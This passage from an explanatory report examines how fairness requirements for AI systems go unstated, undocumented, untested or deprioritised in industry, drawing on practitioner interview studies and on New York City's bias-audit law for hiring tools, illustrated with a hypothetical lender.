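The lender has named an owner for each requirement, but a requirement can still go unmet. The product team may never state it, or may state it only for the credit model. The team may agree on it in a meeting but not write it down, or write it down but never test it. It may also test the system, see it fail, and release it anyway to meet a deadline. Researchers have found signs of all these failures in industry, mostly by interviewing practitioners.

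### Requirements nobody states

In *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 practitioners from 15 companies to rate how important nine qualities were in their own field, from 1 to 5. All 15 gave correctness a 4 or a 5, while ten gave fairness a 1 or a 2. Ratings for explainability and privacy ranged from 1 to 5.

The law explained some of the high ratings. An engineer who works on financial fraud gave fairness a 5 because the company would face legal action if women received lower credit scores than men with similar finances. In a follow-up survey of 50 other practitioners, respondents largely agreed that legal rules determine which qualities get priority (an average of 4.24 out of 5). In their review, Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy came first in all four, which they also connect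 to regulation, but the rankings of fairness and transparency differed between surveys.

*Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (2024) reports interviews with 25 designers, engineers, data scientists, testers and managers from four AI projects at one large South American company. The participants often brought up fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, but said less about transparency and accountability. The interviewers did not ask about these principles by name, which reduced the risk that participants would endorse whatever the interviewer mentioned. But they did ask how participants identify bias and prevent discrimination, which may partly explain why participants talked more about fairness than transparency.

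Online guidance for practitioners offers more principles than measurements. In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) examined non-peer-reviewed blog posts, reports and technical articles. They took the first 100 results from each of four Google searches, kept 65 articles, and extracted 686 relevant passages. Of these, 78 defined fairness requirements. The two most common definitions, with 18 passages each, described fairness as non-discrimination or equal treatment, and as dependent on ethics and context. Only eight passages used a statistical criterion, such as equal true positive rates.

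Another 202 passages covered how teams manage fairness during development. The largest group, 55 passages, was about training models and reducing their bias. Monitoring had 31 passages, data practices 30, requirements and policy 14, and testing nine. The count for requirements is surprisingly low given that every search included the word "requirement" or "specification". These counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from what their companies do, and one long article can contribute several passages.

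Awareness of fairness and explainability seems to be growing. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never considered either relevant to their work, while later studies found much more awareness. Most of these comparisons involve different people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Even so, developers can be aware of a concern without having a requirement for it.

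### Requirements stated for the model alone

In 2021, Habibullah and Horkoff published interviews with ten practitioners, six of them in Sweden, about non-functional requirements for machine learning. They asked which part of a system the practitioners define and measure these requirements for, and allowed more than one answer. The researchers then asked a larger group a similar question about defining requirements, in a survey that ran from September 2021 to April 2022.

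| Scope | Interviewees who define requirements for it (of 10) | Interviewees who measure requirements on it (of 10) | Survey respondents who define requirements for it (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Whole system | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Data | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The survey result is hard to compare with the first result, which it seems to reverse. The survey answers add up to 29, so each respondent apparently chose one option. Someone who defines requirements for both the model and the product would naturally choose "whole system", which includes the model. The respondents also differed from the interviewees. The survey was aimed at people who knew requirements engineering, and 14 of the 30 respondents whose answers were analysed were researchers. Several interviewees did not know the term "non-functional requirement" until the interviewer showed them a list of examples.

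The interview figures are also less certain than they look. The researchers counted one participant under "model" who had said, "I just see the non-functional requirements just for the machine learning system", but "machine learning system" could mean the trained model or the whole product. Many participants found the question hard to answer, which suggests that they did not normally distinguish between the scopes.

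Both groups rarely defined requirements for data. The lender's data-level requirement, on loans to women in the training records, may therefore be the one most at risk of being left undefined. In the survey, 22 of 26 respondents agreed that measuring one requirement can depend on another requirement for a different part of the system. This dependence makes decomposition difficult, but the survey did not cover what respondents did about it.

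### Requirements nobody writes down

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners working across 23 countries. At least six said that their organisations did not document fairness requirements, and one of them explained that the team settled everything in internal meetings. Other participants documented them in issue trackers, shared drives, code repositories or ethics approval documents. The two groups overlap, because the researchers list one participant both among those without documentation and among those who record fairness information in dictionaries.

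Some of what the researchers count as documentation would not help a tester much. Two participants relied on logs and company databases that record data and past runs. At the lender, a tester could learn from such a log that the selection-rate ratio was 0.88 last quarter, but not that the required minimum was 0.90 or who had agreed to it.

Deng and colleagues describe a field study in which a team had not properly recorded how it chose its model's inputs and performance measures, so the evaluation results were later ambiguous and the model's outputs were hard to explain. Since 2023, studies have found that teams document their work more regularly, and some companies have included the quality of documentation in employees' performance targets. But practitioners still report that standards differ between teams, that nobody is clearly responsible for the documents, and that models change faster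 than people can update them. Gaps in documentation are not limited to fairness, since the survey by Kalinowski and colleagues found projects that documented no requirements at all.

### Requirements without a suitable test

Ten of the 26 participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues reported no formal technique for promoting fairness and relied on looking at the data. A few teams measured fairness explicitly. One data science manager used several group fairness measures, including equalised odds, along with a measure of individual fairness. The manager also used a free software library that shows the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. At least seven participants used ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, as a proxy for fairness. One of them considered a model for Covid-19 data fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%.

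A model's overall accuracy can rise while the gap in accuracy between groups widens, which a fairness test should detect. Suppose the lender tests its credit model on 800 men and 200 women. The model is right about 744 of the men (93%) and 156 of the women (78%), so its overall accuracy is 90%. After the model team retrains it, it is right about 760 men (95%) and 150 women (75%), and overall accuracy rises to 91%. A team that uses accuracy as a stand-in for fairness would record an improvement, although the gap between men and women has grown from 15 to 20 percentage points.

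Other teams devised their own tests. A chatbot developer sent the same query with test cases for Christians and Muslims and considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal. This is a paired test of the product's actual output, which is more than many teams do. But the developer also described rephrasing queries many times and picking those on which the chatbot reacted less to sensitive attributes. This was a reasonable fix if the team used it to find safer instructions for the chatbot. If the team kept only those queries for the test, a pass would be very little evidence that the chatbot was fair.

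Teams also have to test new versions of a model, because a fairness test run only before the first release would not cover them. Four of the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed retrain their models on a fixed schedule or after collecting a set amount of new data, because they find it hard to detect reliably when the data have changed. One retrains after finding 50 new fake documents.

Fairness testing seems to have improved. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers often discovered bias by chance or after a public complaint. In studies since 2023, many practitioners describe established procedures for fairness testing. In one of these studies, testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employers helped them learn and use the tools.

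### Requirements that lose to deadlines and features

Most participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out when they had to choose between project goals such as performance, usability and deadlines. Many also put new features first, and one called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said they would deliver on time and tell the customer that some fairness problems remained. Telling the customer is more honest than saying nothing, but at the lender it would not help the women whose applications the system refused in the meantime.

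The data science manager who measured fairness explicitly had one of the most thorough processes in the study. The manager's team discussed fairness when planning its work, reported model results by gender, age and region, and kept records in an issue tracker. But the manager said that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement. This is one person's account, but it supports writing fairness into the requirements instead of relying on the model team's good practice.

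Some teams do put fairness ahead of commercial pressure, even in finance. A researcher who works on emotion detection ranked fairness above performance and would extend a deadline if necessary. A consultant in marketing and real estate would also extend a deadline if she could not guarantee fair data. Two engineers with banking experience put fairness before new features.

The emotion-detection researcher and one of the two banking engineers put fairness first, yet both were among the ten participants without a formal technique, and the engineer was also among the six without documentation. Their commitment may be sincere, but they have little means of knowing whether their systems are fair.

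Teams compromise on accuracy as well as fairness. Practitioners told Wang and colleagues that speed and cost limit how accurate a model can be in services such as search and recommendation. One said that more than 30% of users leave if a search takes longer than a second. These teams accept a less accurate model, but only down to a minimum. The lender's ratio of 0.90 can set a similar minimum for fairness. The head of personal loans can trade fairness against profit above that figure, and the chief risk officer blocks any release below it.

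### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 turned a fairness concern into a legal duty with a prescribed measurement. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

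If a tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex and race or ethnicity. It sets no minimum ratio, so it has a measure but no acceptance criterion. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply with this law by publishing that result, although the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws.

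Few audits have appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues began searching in July 2023 and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Some reports came from software vendors or auditors, so the 44 reports do not represent 44 employers. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, which is roughly ten companies. An industry report estimates that over 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants.

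The other companies are not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city's rules limit "substantially assist" to cases where the tool's output is the only factor in the decision or the most important one, or where the employer uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets this definition. An employer may not need an audit if it treats a score as one of several equally important factors, or if its applicant-tracking software doesn't score anyone.

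In an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer uses no automated tool, uses one that the law does not cover, or is ignoring the law. The audit may also exist but be hard to find, because employers post audits in different parts of their websites and the city keeps no public collection of them. Some companies also replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and could still have missed some audits.

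The city has had similar difficulties. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance checks. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed nothing.

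*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company, gives figures from the review. The department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The department received only two complaints in two years, but this is poor evidence of compliance because applicants who do not know a tool is being used cannot complain about it. The IT company has an interest in making the risk look large. Even if its figures are right, they do not show how many employers in the city break the law, because the 32 companies may not be typical.

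The published audits are not strong evidence of fairness. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in 13 reports, and 96% were above 0.80, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. But employers with bad results may have been less willing to publish them or more likely to decide that the law did not apply. A fifth of the ratios also lacked some information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

Missing data can change whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of selection rates of at least 0.80. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 200 applicants, none of them selected, did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the selection rate for women would be 35% (420 of 1,200) and the ratio would fall to 0.70. If all 200 were men, the rates would be almost equal. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind and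 found that many tools could violate the rule.

The median creates another problem, because employers rarely interview half of all applicants. If an employer interviewed only the tool's top 5%, nearly all of them could be men, and the audit would still report a perfect ratio as long as equal shares of men and women scored above the median. Gerchick and colleagues similarly criticise the audits for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools.

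The lender can avoid one weakness of the New York law by listing in its own rules the systems that each requirement covers, so that no team can decide for itself that it is exempt.

### Software that affects no one

A team may have a good reason for not setting a fairness requirement. Some of the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed work on finding duplicated code, fixing bugs or summarising text, and a fairness rating of 1 may be correct for a tool that finds duplicated code. Ten of 15 practitioners gave fairness a low rating, but this does not mean that ten products treat people unfairly.

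The same reply explains only some of the cases that Boufaied and colleagues describe. The six participants who reported no documentation include one in wireless communication and one in optical detection, where fairness requirements may have little relevance, but also one who works on healthcare apps and one in banking and telecommunications. The ten without a formal technique include people who work on emotion detection, chatbots and healthcare.

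It can also be hard to tell whether software affects people. One participant defined fairness in seemingly technical terms, as a model performing equally well in all regions, whatever the weather or the quality of the data. Yet if a public service used the model's predictions to decide where to send help, people in regions with poor data could receive worse service.

A team that believes fairness does not apply should therefore write down why, in a sentence or two, along with the uses it has considered. The lender's supplier might record that its fraud score affects only which applications a person reviews. That reason would already be doubtful, because review can delay a loan, and it would be false if the lender began using the score to refuse people. If the reason is written down, the lender can then see that the exemption no longer holds. If the document has no fairness entry, nobody can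 tell from it whether the supplier considered fairness.

### Small samples and unchecked answers

The interview studies show how requirements get lost, but they are poor at measuring how often this happens. Habibullah and Horkoff found their ten participants through colleagues, industry events and referrals, and Boufaied and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts. Even if Habibullah and Horkoff had chosen participants at random, a result of eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Counts of how many participants mentioned a technique may also understate its use, because a participant who did not mention it in an open conversation may still use it.

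The choice of participants can skew results in either direction. People who agree to an hour's interview about fairness may care about it more than their colleagues do. Researchers may also answer differently from people in companies. In the follow-up survey to Habibullah and Horkoff's interviews, none of the respondents who worked only in industry rated fairness as very important, while those who combined industry with academic work rated it much higher on average. The 26 participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues include a professor and several AI researchers, so the study may overstate how much attention industry pays to fairness.

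An interview can also change the understanding it is meant to measure. One participant told Boufaied and colleagues that he was hearing about fairness for the first time, then gave a reasonable definition after some discussion and guidance. The researchers count this as implicit understanding, but he may have learned the definition during the conversation. The same three researchers also conducted both these interviews and the review of online articles, so the studies are not fully independent.

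The more basic weakness is that interviewers seldom check the answers. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people work and asks them questions as they do it. The experiments on explanations found false claims of compliance, which is a reason to treat unchecked claims about fairness with caution.

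Studies that examine documents, code or decisions avoid this problem, but each covers only part of the path from requirement to outcome. Eckhardt and colleagues read companies' specifications without checking whether the finished software met them. The study of fairness libraries examined code, which cannot show why a team chose a particular measure. Gerchick and colleagues could analyse only the audits that companies chose to publish. Galdón-Clavell followed real decisions through a whole hiring process, but for only one agency. A more complete study would trace one written requirement to its test, the test's results, the release decision, and the outcomes for the people affected.

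The effect of better requirements on outcomes is also uncertain, because none of these studies measured whether applicants or patients fared better after a team wrote clearer requirements. The experiments on explanations come closest, and they give reason for doubt, because neither more detailed wording nor enforcement made most of the explanations understandable.

Simply comparing results before and after a new requirement could easily mislead. At Barcelona's employment agency, the shortlisting gap between men and women narrowed over five years without any documented intervention. If the agency had adopted a fairness requirement at the start, it would probably have credited the requirement with the improvement.

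A lender with several products could collect better evidence of a system-level fairness requirement's effect by introducing it for each product at a different time. It might apply the requirement to car loans in January and to personal loans in July, and track the selection-rate ratio for both throughout the year. If the ratio improved for car loans in the spring but not for personal loans until the autumn, the requirement would be a more likely cause than a change in the economy. With only two products, this could still be a coincidence, so a large lender should stagger the change across many branches in random order.
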